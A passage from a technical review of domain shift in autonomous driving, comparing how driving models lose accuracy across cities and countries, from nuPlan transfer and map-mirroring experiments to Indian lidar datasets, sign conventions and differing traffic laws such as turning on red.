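
This design avoids two weaknesses of the Boston-to-Singapore test. Both versions of each model are tested on the same Pittsburgh scenes, so the difficulty of the city doesn't explain the gap between them. The small loss in the other cities also shows that training on 9% fewer scenes is not the main cause. The 95% confidence intervals for the Pittsburgh losses are 7.7 to 15.0 points for DiffusionDrive and 7.7 to 13.6 for LTF. The rig and the labels were the same, and two of the three remaining cities also have right-hand traffic.

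DiffusionDrive, which uses lidar, lost as much accuracy as the camera-only LTF. The two models also have different planners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor, but it gives no sign that measuring distances directly helps a model stay accurate in a new city.

Ego-MLP receives no data about the street, so its loss of 3.3 points must come from how vehicles move in Pittsburgh, such as their typical speeds and the shape of their turns. Road layout and local driving habits both affect this movement. Subtracting 3.3 from the other two models' losses leaves about 7 points that depend on what the sensors record. This is only a rough estimate, because a model with cameras may rely less on the vehicle's recent motion.

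The other 7 points may have little to do with Pittsburgh's character. Poh and colleagues trained further versions with separate training and test areas within each city. These versions had seen Pittsburgh, but not the streets on which they were tested. The researchers compared them with versions trained on the usual division, which had passed most of the test streets on other drives. Over 1,593 Pittsburgh scenes that were new to both, the average losses come to:

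| Model | Loss with no training in Pittsburgh | Loss with training on other Pittsburgh streets |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| LTF | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Ego-MLP | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The two columns use different test scenes, and the mix of cities in the training data also changed, so individual rows aren't directly comparable. Overall, though, the models' scores fell about as much in a new city as on new streets in a city they had been trained on. The versions trained on the usual division had no clear advantage in the 210 Pittsburgh scenes where no training drive had passed. The DiffusionDrive version scored 2.7 points higher than its counterpart, while the LTF version scored 1.0 point lower.

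A model could lose as much accuracy in the next neighbourhood as in a new city. A developer who holds out a city and sees accuracy fall by 11 points could therefore easily, and wrongly, attribute the drop to steep hills, old bridges or the local custom at left turns.

According to Poh and colleagues, however, Löwens and colleagues found no drop when they trained another camera model, DrivoR, without Pittsburgh and tested it on a newer version of the benchmark. Half of that test is artificial views rendered from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the benchmark's real recordings and measured losses of 19.4 and 15.9 points. They didn't run the artificial part or train DrivoR without Pittsburgh, so either the model or the type of test could explain the different results.

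### Mirroring the map to isolate the side of the road

Wang and colleagues trained a planner to drive in new cities without human demonstrations from those cities. They mirrored the map to separate which side of the road vehicles drive on from the other differences between Boston and Singapore. In a mirrored Singapore, vehicles keep right, as in Boston. The planner receives only positions and road data, so mirroring doesn't introduce backwards text or other oddities that a camera would pick up.

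They trained one planner per city to imitate human drivers, using 3,200 scenarios per city, and tested each planner on 800 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a vehicle reached its goal.

| Trained in | Boston | Boston, mirrored | Singapore | Singapore, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.77 | – | 42.25 | 43.96 |
| Singapore | 36.67 | 38.20 | 55.49 | – |

The two planners do almost equally well in the cities where they were trained, so neither city seems much harder for a local planner. The transfer gap is 13.2 points in Singapore and 19.1 in Boston. Mirroring recovers 1.7 points (13%) of the gap in Singapore and 1.5 points (8%) in Boston.

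Even these small gains are uncertain. If each of the 800 scenarios counted as one trial, the standard error of each score would be about 1.7 points, as large as the gains. A second score, which measures how closely the planned motion resembles local drivers' motion, fell slightly in both mirrored cities.

The test probably understates how much the side of the road matters in real traffic. In these simulations, copies of the same planner drive every moving vehicle. If they all keep right in Singapore, they can often pass each other safely, but a single vehicle keeping right among human drivers would meet oncoming traffic head-on. Each planner also receives a goal position, normally on the correct side of the road, which draws the vehicle towards that side. Wang and colleagues still show head-on collisions in both directions of transfer. In one Singapore scene, two vehicles driven by the Boston-trained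 planner drift to their right and hit each other after 3.3 seconds.

The mirror test therefore shows that matching the side of the road is not enough for a planner to transfer well. The side of the road may still matter for safety, because driving on the wrong side can be fatal even if it happens too rarely to change the success rate much.

A test between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both have right-hand traffic, supports the first conclusion. Wang and colleagues moved the Boston planner to Pittsburgh and then trained it further on Pittsburgh's map. The further training brought an improvement comparable to that in the tests between cities that drive on opposite sides of the road.

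### Road geometry and lane topology

After mirroring, the Boston planner still scores 11.5 points below the Singapore planner in Singapore, and the Singapore planner scores 17.6 points below the Boston planner in Boston. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to differences in road geometry, junctions, lane widths and traffic density. They didn't vary these factors separately, but how the vehicles fail gives some evidence of which ones matter.

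| Outcome | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, no collision | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Left the road and collided | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Collided, stayed on the road | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 63.3% |

Vehicles left the road in 36.0% of cases when a Boston-trained planner was used in Singapore and in 26.9% when a Singapore-trained planner was used in Boston. Singapore's narrower lanes would explain the difference, because they leave less room for error. In one example, two vehicles under the Boston-trained planner leave a narrow Singapore street within 2.4 seconds. But locally trained planners also failed in about 44% of cases, and Wang and colleagues don't give the causes of those failures, so the move may not account for all of the road departures.

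Stronger evidence about the roads comes from their training method, NOMAD, which gives the planner the new city's map without any recordings of people driving there:

1. The planner learns to imitate human drivers in the source city.
2. A simulator loads pieces of the target city's map and places vehicles and goals on them, using known speed limits and an estimate of traffic density.
3. Copies of the planner drive all the vehicles. Each receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
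4. A further penalty keeps the planner's choices close to those it learned from human drivers in the source city.

In Singapore, this reduced the share of vehicles that left the road from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share that ran out of time from 20.5% to 6.5%. The overall failure rate fell from 57.7% to 7.7% in Singapore and from 63.3% to 13.6% in Boston.

To test whether simulator training improves the planner regardless of the map, Wang and colleagues gave the Boston planner the same kind of training on Boston's roads and then tested it in Singapore. It improved, but its success rate levelled off well below that of the planner trained in the simulator on Singapore's map. Using the target city's map therefore adds a benefit beyond that of simulator training alone.

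The effects of lane width, curvature, lane connections and the side of the road traffic drives on are still mixed together. Researchers could use the simulator to separate them, for example by widening Singapore's lanes without changing its junctions, or by replacing its junctions with Boston's while keeping the lane widths. Either test would require training a new reference planner on the altered map.

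The available maps also don't mark kerbside parking, so the training scenarios contained few realistic rows of parked cars. Wang and colleagues show an adapted planner driving so cautiously beside many parked vehicles that it doesn't reach its goal in time. Vehicles that start in unmapped car parks behave erratically.

If road geometry is a major cause, developers might be able to predict the loss of accuracy from maps before recording anything. The map look-up that Kroth and colleagues propose could supply each city's junction types and road widths. But the four nuPlan cities give only twelve pairings of a training city with a different test city, and six of those involve Singapore, where cars drive on the other side of the road. With so few cases, several map measures could appear to predict the loss equally well by chance. Datasets that cover more cities with the same sensor rig would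 provide a better test.

### Traffic density and other drivers

Traffic density usually differs between cities, but it may matter less than the roads for the planner that Wang and colleagues tested. They report that adaptation still works when the density estimate for the new city is imprecise. That result does not necessarily apply to detectors, because density affects how many objects are hidden from a detector and how many examples it learns from, as the pedestrians in Waymo's data illustrate.

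Local driving habits are harder to assess with these designs. The simulations that use copies of one planner leave out how Singapore's human drivers would respond to it. In NAVSIM, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. A planner that hesitates too long can lose points for slow progress, but no vehicle behind it changes lanes or pulls out in front of it in response. The transfer gaps measured in these tests therefore exclude part of the effect of local habits.

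Wang and colleagues tested whether recorded driving from Singapore helps a planner that already has the map. They trained another planner on 3,200 Singapore scenarios with human paths, then gave it the same simulated practice. It did only modestly better than the planner trained without recordings of Singapore drivers. The recordings may mostly teach a planner how to follow the local roads. The gain could also be small because the test had no human drivers, so learning how they behave would do little to improve a planner's score. Replacing some of the copies with models trained separately on Boston and Singapore drivers, while keeping the map fixed, would show how much of the loss depends on the other drivers.

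## Datasets from regions with different road users

In Hyderabad or Dhaka, a driving model has to handle auto-rickshaws, hand carts, animals and motorcycles carrying several people, which are rare or missing in data from Boston or Karlsruhe. The model can fail on them because its label list has no class for the object, because the object belongs to a known class but looks unlike the training examples, or because the object moves in a way that the model's design doesn't allow for.

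### The India Driving Dataset

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,004 labelled camera images from 182 drives in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore. Its labels follow the style of Cityscapes, with added classes for auto-rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis), animals, billboards and kerbs. Most vehicle classes cover 5 to 10 times as many pixels as in Cityscapes. Since IDD has about 1.5 times as many pixels in total, these classes fill roughly three to six times as large a share of its images. Motorcycles are far more common than in Cityscapes and often carry more than one person. Animals are among the classes with the fewest pixels.

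Many roads in IDD have no clear edge. Mud covers some of them, and a car can often drive on the ground alongside. IDD therefore has separate labels for road, flat ground that is drivable but unsafe, and flat ground that isn't drivable. Networks trained on Cityscapes often label the ground beside the road as road, so a planner that relied on them could steer onto a soft verge. A network trained on IDD still confuses the two kinds of flat ground with each other and with vegetation.

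Varma and colleagues trained one copy of a segmentation network on Cityscapes and another on IDD, then tested both on IDD. They scored the models only on 16 classes that several datasets share. The table gives the IoU for eight of these classes and the average for all 16.

| Class | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on IDD | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 72 | 92 | 20 |
| Pavement | 22 | 68 | 46 |
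| Person | 30 | 73 | 43 |
| Motorcycle | 47 | 80 | 33 |
| Car | 58 | 89 | 31 |
| Bus | 19 | 78 | 59 |
| Building | 32 | 75 | 43 |
| Sky | 68 | 97 | 29 |
| All 16 classes | 34 | 70 | 36 |

On Cityscapes, the IDD-trained network scored 49 and the Cityscapes-trained one 76, a smaller gap of 27 points. IDD has about twice as many labelled images, which may partly explain why this gap is smaller.

Unfamiliar road users can't be the only cause of the accuracy loss on IDD. The average gap is 41 points for the six classes of people and vehicles, but it is still 34 points for the other ten. Even for sky, the gap is 29 points, which haze, dust, strong shadows or the camera could have caused. Varma and colleagues report that Cityscapes-trained networks did worse in heavy shadow and low light.

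Differences in labelling are a smaller concern here than in most cross-dataset tests, because IDD's annotators first relabelled Cityscapes images until their labels agreed with the originals by more than 95%. But Cityscapes has no class for billboards or kerbs, so its labellers had to label those pixels as something else, which may account for some of the loss on buildings and pavements.

### Objects missing from the label list

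A detector without an auto-rickshaw class will either misclassify an auto-rickshaw or fail to detect it. More training data from the source city won't help, because the label list would still lack that class.

The published transfer scores barely measure this kind of failure, because researchers usually compare only the classes that two datasets share. The 16 classes in the IDD test include neither auto-rickshaws nor animals. In *BMD-45*, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images from traffic cameras in Bangalore, comparing only cars, buses and vans. A detector trained on UA-DETRAC, a dataset of Chinese highway traffic, scored 33.6 mAP, while one trained on the Bangalore images scored 83.8.

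The score of 83.8 may be somewhat too high because volunteers made the labels by correcting boxes that an earlier version of the same detector had drawn. The final labels may still reflect how that detector draws boxes.

Sharma and colleagues also left bicycles and motorcycles out of their comparison with IDD, because their own bounding boxes include the rider while IDD's usually cover only the vehicle. The comparison therefore omits some of the most distinctive vehicles in Indian traffic.

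Adding classes for local vehicles is difficult. IDD has a catch-all class for vehicles that fit nowhere else, but even a network trained on IDD scored below 25 on it. *Performance Analysis of YOLO-based Architectures for Vehicle Detection from Traffic Images* (2022) used 21 vehicle types in Bangladesh, including the human hauler, the wheelbarrow and the gas-powered three-wheeler. *BadODD* (2024), a dataset from nine Bangladeshi districts, has 13 classes based on vehicle characteristics rather than local names, so that new types can fit into existing classes. A developer training on both datasets would first have to reconcile their labels, even though they come from the same country.

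### Known classes that look different

Cityscapes includes a motorcycle class, but a motorcycle carrying three people has a different outline from one with a single rider. This difference may partly explain the 33-point gap for motorcycles in IDD, though the cameras and light also changed.

Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani (2027), in *BhopalMLS*, isolated the effect of variety within a class. They scanned about 10 kilometres of narrow streets in Bhopal, India, with a handheld lidar, on foot and from a slow two-wheeler. Their labels distinguish 62 kinds of object, including 15 kinds of vehicle, which they grouped into 12 broad classes for training. They then trained the same network on four parts of the data, each with the same number of labelled points:

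- a random sample;
- only regular streets;
- only the most common kind of object in each class, which for vehicles meant two-wheelers;
- the same selection, but with cars in place of two-wheelers.

The network trained only on regular streets transferred to other datasets about as well as the one trained on the random sample. When each class contained only one kind of object, the average score fell by 13.0 points. Using cars instead of two-wheelers as the vehicle examples recovered 7.5 of those points and raised the IoU for vehicles from 4–14% to 70–95%. A network that has learned "vehicle" only from two-wheelers therefore misses most cars. A second network showed a similar drop of 13.3 points.

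All four versions used the same lidar, labelling rules and city, so these can't explain the differences. The experiment tests transfer from Bhopal to other places, but a network that learned to recognise vehicles mainly from German cars would probably have the same problem with auto-rickshaws.

Some classes seem to transfer much better than others. In *IDD-3D*, Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues (2022) labelled 15,500 lidar scans from Hyderabad, some with 50 to 60 objects or more. They expected the different mix of classes and lidar data to make direct transfer unproductive, so instead of testing it, they trained one CenterPoint detector from scratch and another after pretraining on nuScenes. Pretraining raised the average AP over ten classes from 50.0 to 52.0. Nearly all of the gain came from buses, which rose from 59.1 to 78.5. The average for the other nine classes was 49.0 either way,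 and pedestrians fell from 28.6 to 22.5.

### Objects that move differently

In 2017, news outlets reported that kangaroos confused Volvo's cars. The system involved was Large Animal Detection, a feature of the S90 and XC90 that detects deer, elk and caribou (Matthews, 2017). Drivers in Sweden hit about 20 moose a day, which is one reason Volvo developed such systems (World Economic Forum, 2017). David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that a kangaroo in mid-hop looks farther away than it is, then closer when it lands.

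The explanation fits the geometry of a camera. Matthews reports that the system uses the ground as its reference for distance. If a camera at height *h* assumes that an animal's feet are on the road when they are actually at height *y*, then

estimated distance = true distance × *h* / (*h* − *y*)

To a camera 1.6 metres above the road, a kangaroo that is 40 metres away and half a metre off the ground appears to be 58 metres away. When it lands, the estimate drops back to 40 metres. The motoring site The Drive notes that Volvo's tests in Sweden had used moose, which hid the problem because moose stay fairly level as they move.

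These reports rely on ABC's interview and give no detection rates or distance errors. They also differ on what Volvo was testing. Just Auto, a trade publication, says it tested self-driving XC90s in a nature reserve near Canberra from late 2015, while Matthews describes a driver-assistance feature. Volvo expected to find a technical solution. The reports are therefore good evidence that engineers found a fault, but not that self-driving cars in general can't handle kangaroos. Pickett also said that a kangaroo's shape changes between sitting, standing and hopping, so its appearance may have caused problems too.

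Road users can also move in unfamiliar ways. *HetroD* (2026) contains more than 65,400 road-user paths filmed by drones, 70% of which belong to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The recordings include hook turns, in which a rider turns across traffic in two stages, and motorcycles riding between lanes. *DAVE* (2024) labels 16 types of action in Asian traffic, such as zigzagging and cutting in. Labelled paths let researchers test a trajectory predictor on unfamiliar movement without adding a detector's errors.

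### Recognition without local labels

Open-vocabulary detectors take class names as text, so in principle they can find an auto-rickshaw without any labelled examples from India. Sharma and colleagues tested one such detector, Grounding DINO, on about 3,000 expert-labelled images from Bangalore's traffic cameras. It scored 13 mAP, compared with 46 for the best detector trained on IDD. Local labels therefore helped a great deal, even though IDD's images were taken from a car rather than a traffic camera.

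The average doesn't show whether Grounding DINO failed on local vehicles in particular. The traffic cameras are 4 to 8 metres above the road and capture many small, overlapping vehicles, which could make even ordinary cars hard to detect. Grounding DINO also dates from 2024 or earlier, so newer detectors may do better.

In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three small open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh. The instructions identified the scenes as Bangladeshi traffic and listed the possible hazards, including rickshaws, animals and carts, and waterlogging.

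| Model | Correct main hazard | Correct timing of the risk | Correct severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.2% | 9.2% | 58.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.0% | 12.4% | 61.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 27.6% | 1.6% | 49.8% |

The models correctly judged whether a scene contained a major hazard in 88.0% to 89.2% of cases, but always answering "yes" would have been correct in 89.0%. InternVL3-8B had the best score for severity but identified none of the 58 most severe cases.

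These scores depend on judgement as well as recognition. Each image has only one correct main hazard, so a model could recognise a rickshaw and still be marked wrong for naming it as the main hazard. Four students each labelled a quarter of the images, and two of them then reviewed all 500, including their own. There is no independent second set of labels to measure how often people would agree on the main hazard. The test also has no comparable scenes from Europe or the United States, so it can't show whether the models do worse because the scenes are from Bangladesh.

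*Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025) compares how people and vision-language models answer questions about dashcam videos from three cities in Peru. The dataset contains 200 five-second clips, but the preliminary analysis used only seven videos. Neither that analysis nor the Bangladeshi test is enough to judge how well the largest models of 2026 recognise local road users.

### What a new regional dataset can show

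A dataset from a new region can show that existing models do badly there, but the recording method usually changes too. *BadODD* uses smartphone footage, *Robusto-1* uses footage from two different dashcams, and *MotoVerse* (2026) uses recordings from motorcycles, whose view is less stable than a car's. Coverage also remains uneven. *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* (2024), for example, lists competitions on recognising potholes and identifying road segments, but these don't test how a model handles African traffic.

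Comparing two datasets from the same country helps show how much of an accuracy loss can occur without a change of region. Chauhan and colleagues tested transfer between BhopalMLS and four other lidar datasets. One of these, Ke-MLS, also comes from India, but it was recorded with a different lidar on a car, in a greener, less built-up area. The table gives one network's mIoU over the classes that each pair of datasets shares.

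| Other dataset | Country | Trained on BhopalMLS, tested on the other | Trained and tested on the other | Trained on the other, tested on BhopalMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke-MLS | India | 56.8 | 66.7 | 34.0 |
| Toronto-3D | Canada | 77.3 | 88.4 | 51.7 |
| Paris-Lille-3D | France | 55.7 | 84.8 | 27.1 |
| SemanticKITTI | Germany | 40.1 | 77.1 | 35.5 |

The network trained on BhopalMLS scored 71.3 in Bhopal over all 12 classes. The network trained on Ke-MLS therefore has a transfer gap of 37.3 points there, even though both datasets come from the same country. The gap from Bhopal to Toronto is only 11.1 points, but that test covers just seven classes and is probably easier.

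Chauhan and colleagues emphasise that, in every pair of datasets, a network trained on BhopalMLS and tested on the other dataset scored higher than one trained on the other and tested on BhopalMLS. For the three Western datasets, this may be partly because Bhopal is harder for a network to label correctly. That can't explain the result for Ke-MLS, because even a network trained on Ke-MLS scores lower there than a network trained on BhopalMLS does in Bhopal.

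A detector trained on TrafficCAM, another set of Indian traffic-camera images, scored 47.4 mAP on the Bangalore traffic-camera images, compared with 79.8 for a detector trained locally. The gap is 32 points even though both datasets come from India and use the same general type of camera. Sharma and colleagues attribute it largely to TrafficCAM's small size and narrow range of viewpoints.

Gaps of more than 30 points can occur between datasets from one country, so a similar gap between a European dataset and an Indian one can't be attributed to Indian road users without further tests. Retraining on selected parts of one dataset, as Chauhan and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Researchers could do the same with IDD by removing every image of a motorcycle with more than one rider from the training set and training a network on the remaining images. They could then measure how much less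 accurate it is on such motorcycles than a network trained on a random sample of the same size.

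## Comparisons of signs, markings and traffic rules

A difference in traffic rules may not be visible in camera images, whereas an auto-rickshaw is visible even if the model has no class for it. Two junctions with a red light can look the same, but a driver is allowed to turn right at one and must wait at the other. Treaties, sign manuals and traffic codes give the correct action in each place, so comparing them shows where a model trained in one country is likely to go wrong in another.

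### Two systems of signs

Most European countries follow the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention. The version from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *Convention On Road Signs And Signals* (1968), includes the amendments in force by November 1995. The United States has its own Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) published the 11th edition in December 2023 and revised it in December 2025.

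| Feature | Vienna Convention | MUTCD, 11th edition |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Triangle with a red border or yellow diamond, as each country chooses | Yellow diamond |
| Words on signs | Symbols preferred, any words in a national language | Many signs with words only |
| Line between opposing traffic | White or yellow | Yellow |
| Line between lanes in the same direction | White or yellow | White |
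| Single solid line between those lanes | Forbids crossing | Discourages crossing |
| Main traffic signals | Before the junction or above its middle | Normally beyond the junction |

Many countries fit neither column exactly. According to AARoads Wiki's *Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, Canada and Australia base their signs largely on the MUTCD, while Ireland, Japan, Thailand and New Zealand, among others, mix the two systems.

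### Warning signs

Some sign shapes have different meanings in the United States and Europe. On American roads, a triangle with a red border is usually a yield sign, which points down. A model trained there could mistake a European warning triangle, which points up, for a yield sign. In much of Europe, a yellow diamond with a white border marks a priority road, where drivers on side roads have to give way. A model trained there could make the more dangerous mistake of taking an American warning diamond for that sign and expecting crossing traffic to stop.

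Signs of the same shape also differ in size. The Vienna Convention's normal-sized diamond warning sign measures about 60 centimetres a side. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) sets the side of a typical warning sign at 30 inches (76 centimetres) on single-lane roads and 36 inches (91 centimetres) on multi-lane ones. To a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, the 76-centimetre diamond is about 27 pixels tall at 50 metres, but the 60-centimetre one is that tall only at 39 metres. A model that needs 27 pixels to read a sign would therefore read the smaller one 11 metres later, or 0.8 seconds later at 50 km/h.

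The use of text on signs also differs between countries. The American manual includes signs that consist only of text, such as HILL BLOCKS VIEW and WATCH FOR STOPPED TRAFFIC, and lets state and local agencies write new ones for conditions that the standard signs don't cover. A classifier trained on pictograms may recognise the yellow diamond but has no class for the message. European signs contain fewer words, but those words can decide whether a rule applies. A German panel reading "bei Nässe" limits the speed restriction above it to wet roads, and a model that can't read it will also slow down on dry roads.

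Results for sign recognition across two countries are hard to interpret unless it is clear which signs were counted. Suppose the target country has 100 equally common sign classes, 60 of which have a close match in the source country. A source-trained classifier that scores 95% on the shared classes would score at most 57% on all 100, because its label list lacks the other 40. A useful test would include both figures and the score on signs that have the same meaning in both countries but look different.

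### Lines on the road

In the United States, yellow lines separate opposing traffic and white lines separate lanes moving in the same direction (FHWA, *Part 3 Markings*, 2023). The Vienna Convention permits either colour for both purposes, provided that each country uses one colour for each class of marking. In a country that uses white for both, an American-trained model could mistake the oncoming lane for a second lane in its own direction and move into it to overtake.

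In Germany, yellow lines are temporary markings that override the white ones, under section 39 of the road traffic regulations (StVO). A model that treats every yellow line as the boundary with oncoming traffic would misread the lanes at German roadworks.

Lines of the same colour and pattern can have different legal effects in different countries. A single solid white line between two lanes discourages crossing in the United States but forbids it under the Vienna Convention. Two solid lines mean the same as one under the Convention, whereas the American manual uses a double line for the strictest restrictions. A planner that applies the American rules in a country that follows the Convention may therefore change lanes illegally, even if the perception model detects every line correctly.

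Differences in broken lines are less obvious. American guidance recommends 10-foot dashes with 30-foot gaps. Under the Convention, shorter gaps warn that a solid line or a dangerous stretch is ahead. A model that classifies lines only as broken or solid cannot detect that warning.

### Traffic signals before and beyond the junction

In the United States, the red light a driver waits at is usually across the junction. The *Delaware Administrative Code* requires the main signals to be at least 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the stop line, and no more than 180 feet (55 metres) unless there is an extra signal on the near side. Caltrans' *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), California's version of the federal chapter, requires both main signals to be on the far side if they are on posts. Under the Vienna Convention, signals must be before the junction or above its middle, and repeating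 them on the far side is optional.

A planner could learn from American recordings to stop about 20 metres short of a red light. Where the light is at the stop line, the vehicle would stop 20 metres too early. A planner that has learned to stop at the light would make the opposite error in Delaware and drive into the junction. Giving the planner the stop line's position from a map would prevent both errors.

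The model must also match each signal to its junction. If two European junctions are 50 metres apart, the near-side signal of the second is about where the far-side signal of the first would be in the United States. A model trained on American data could therefore enter the first junction on red because the light at the second is green.

Near-side signals can also leave the camera's view. If a signal hangs 5 metres above the road and the camera is 1.5 metres high, the signal is 9 degrees above the horizontal from 22 metres away and 41 degrees from 4 metres away. The front camera in nuScenes has a focal length of about 1,260 pixels and images 900 pixels high, so it covers about 20 degrees above its centre. If the camera is level, the signal is out of the image when the car is within about 10 metres of it. The Convention allows repeat signals at the driver's eye level, which would help if the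 model has learned to detect them.

The order of the lights in horizontal signals can be reversed between countries. The Convention requires the red light to be on the side opposite to the direction of traffic, so red is on the left where traffic drives on the right, and vice versa. At night, when glare washes out the colours, a model may rely on the position of the lit lamp. A model trained on horizontal signals in right-hand traffic would then classify red as green in a left-hand country. Developers can force the model to rely on colour instead by mirroring half of their training images, but they also have to swap the labels of left and right arrows.

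The sequence of lights also differs. Under the Convention, amber may appear with red to show that the signal is about to change, but drivers must still wait. American signals go directly from red to green, so a model trained on American data would have no examples of the combination. It might mistake red and amber for amber alone, which allows drivers to continue if they are too close to stop safely.

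### Rules that the image doesn't show

Better sign recognition wouldn't be enough to make a planner follow the law. FHWA notes in its manual that "Signs are not typically used to confirm rules of the road," which drivers are supposed to know already.

The rules for turning on red vary by place. Section 21453 of the California Vehicle Code lets a driver turn right at a steady red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. Section 4-03 of New York City's traffic rules forbids the turn unless a sign allows it. At a junction with no sign about turning, a driver who has stopped at a red light may therefore turn right in San Francisco but not in Manhattan, even if the camera image is the same. Under Article 23 of the Vienna Convention, a red light prohibits all movement unless an additional green arrow is lit. When the arrow is lit, a driver in a lane reserved for its direction must go if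 waiting would block the vehicles behind.

Priority rules at unmarked junctions also differ between places. Article R415-5 of the French Code de la route requires a driver to give way to vehicles from the right. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code gives priority to the vehicle that has already entered the junction, and to the one on the right only if both enter at the same time. A driving planner that follows the California rule may go first when it should wait if it reaches a French junction slightly ahead of a car from the right.

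In France, priority at a circular junction depends on its signs. At a signed roundabout, Article R415-10 requires entering traffic to give way to vehicles already circulating. Without those signs, the ordinary rule applies, and circulating vehicles must give way to those entering from the right. A planner that recognises roundabouts by shape alone will apply the wrong priority rule at unsigned junctions.

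California and Germany have different rules for passing a stopped school bus with flashing lights. Section 22454 of the California Vehicle Code requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road while the bus's red lights flash. Section 20 of the German StVO lets drivers in both directions pass a bus at a stop with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace. In California, a planner trained in Germany would detect the bus and slow down as German law requires, but would then pass it illegally while children were getting off.

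Other rules are partly visible:

- **Bus lanes.** Article 26bis of the Vienna Convention specifies distinctive lines and the word BUS or the letter A, but leaves it to national law when other vehicles may use or cross the lane. A model that recognises the lane still can't tell whether it may enter to turn.
- **Box junctions.** Rule 174 of the British Highway Code forbids drivers to enter a box of yellow crossed lines unless their exit is clear, except when waiting to turn right. Article 23 of the Convention has a similar rule for any junction with signals, without requiring paint. A planner that keeps only painted boxes clear would block junctions elsewhere.
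- **Hook turns.** At signed junctions in Melbourne, rule 34 of Victoria's Road Safety Road Rules 2017 requires a driver turning right to move to the left and wait for the cross street's signal to turn green. The sign is visible, but it doesn't explain the manoeuvre.
- **Built-up areas.** Under Article 13bis of the Convention, the sign at the start of a built-up area brings the country's general urban rules into force. These normally include a speed limit, which a model can't read from the sign.

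A sign also applies only for a certain distance. Under Article 13 of the Convention, a restriction ends at the next junction unless another sign repeats or changes it. A planner that keeps to each speed limit until it detects a new one would drive too slowly after the junction.

### Learning a rule from local driving

These differences are concept shift, so more data from California would only reinforce California's rules. Unlabelled images from Manhattan wouldn't help much either, because a photograph of a car waiting at a red light doesn't show whether the driver was obeying a ban on turning, letting a pedestrian cross or waiting to go straight.

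Recordings of local driving contain more information because they include what drivers did. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of drivers with a clear gap turn right on red where it is legal and 2% do so where it is illegal. A driver with a clear gap is then 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9 times as likely to wait where the turn is banned as where it is legal. If drivers act independently, seeing three in a row wait despite a clear gap multiplies the odds of a ban by about 118. A few recordings could therefore be enough to infer the rule for common situations.

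The calculation requires the researcher or the model to identify which drivers wanted to turn and had a clear gap. It also works badly for rare events, because a fleet might record thousands of red lights in a month but no school bus with its lights flashing on a two-lane road. Where most drivers break a rule, a planner that imitates them will learn to break it too.

Pooling data from different cities also causes errors if the input doesn't identify the city. If half of the training examples come from each kind of city, the best prediction under the invented figures is a 41% chance of turning, which is wrong in both. The planner needs an input that distinguishes them, such as its location or a map that marks which junctions permit the turn.

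A map without such marks leaves these rules out. Wang and colleagues adapted a Boston planner to Singapore by having it practise on Singapore's map, on the hypothesis that the map determines much of the difference in how best to drive in each city. But the planner's reward included no separate penalty for running a red light or failing to give way. Copies of the planner drove all the vehicles, so they could cross a junction in any consistent order, even an illegal one, without colliding. The success rates of around 90% therefore do not show that the planner obeyed Singapore's priority rules.

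### Supplying the rule as text

Traffic law already exists in writing, so a developer can give it to a language model instead of waiting for examples. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) presents a system of this kind called LLaDA. It works in three steps:

1. The system receives a description in words of the scene, the unexpected situation and the vehicle's original plan.
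2. A language model revises the plan to comply with the local traffic law.
3. In an automated vehicle, a separate planner turns the revised plan into a new series of positions.

LLaDA can also advise human drivers away from home, who describe their problem aloud, but it corrects them only when they ask. A Californian in Manhattan who assumes that turning on red is legal has no reason to ask, so the system helps least with rules that drivers don't know are different. An automated version would have the same problem unless it checked the law at every junction or could otherwise detect that its usual plan might be illegal.

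The system's developers surveyed people on how useful and accurate its advice was in difficult traffic situations. Such a survey can show whether people think the advice is right, but measuring how often the vehicle breaks the law requires driving tests with a legal answer for each scene.

Written traffic rules also leave out much of what differs between cities. Wang and colleagues consider LLaDA effective for explicit rules, but argue that it struggles with behaviour that depends on road geometry, which no traffic code describes. For example, a code may require a driver to give way at a narrow bend without explaining how far to pull over. Wang and colleagues' own method trains a planner in simulation on a map, which can teach it to take the bend but not who has priority there. The two methods could be combined, using the written rules to determine which manoeuvres are legal and the simulator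 to teach the vehicle to carry them out.

Some instructions are in neither the code's standard case nor the map. In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* (Koopman), Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, notes that solid and flashing emergency lights have different meanings in different cities. If a person waves a Waymo car through a red light, the car can query a remote operator about whether that person has the authority to do so. The operator's answer covers that one scene.

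### From a legal difference to a lost score

A list of legal differences between two places doesn't show how much accuracy a model will lose. Driving on the left is perhaps the most conspicuous difference between Boston and Singapore, yet mirroring the map recovered only about a tenth of the planner's transfer gap. The number of differences is also a poor guide, because two countries could have hundreds of different signs that rarely affect a vehicle's path and one different priority rule that affects it at every other junction.

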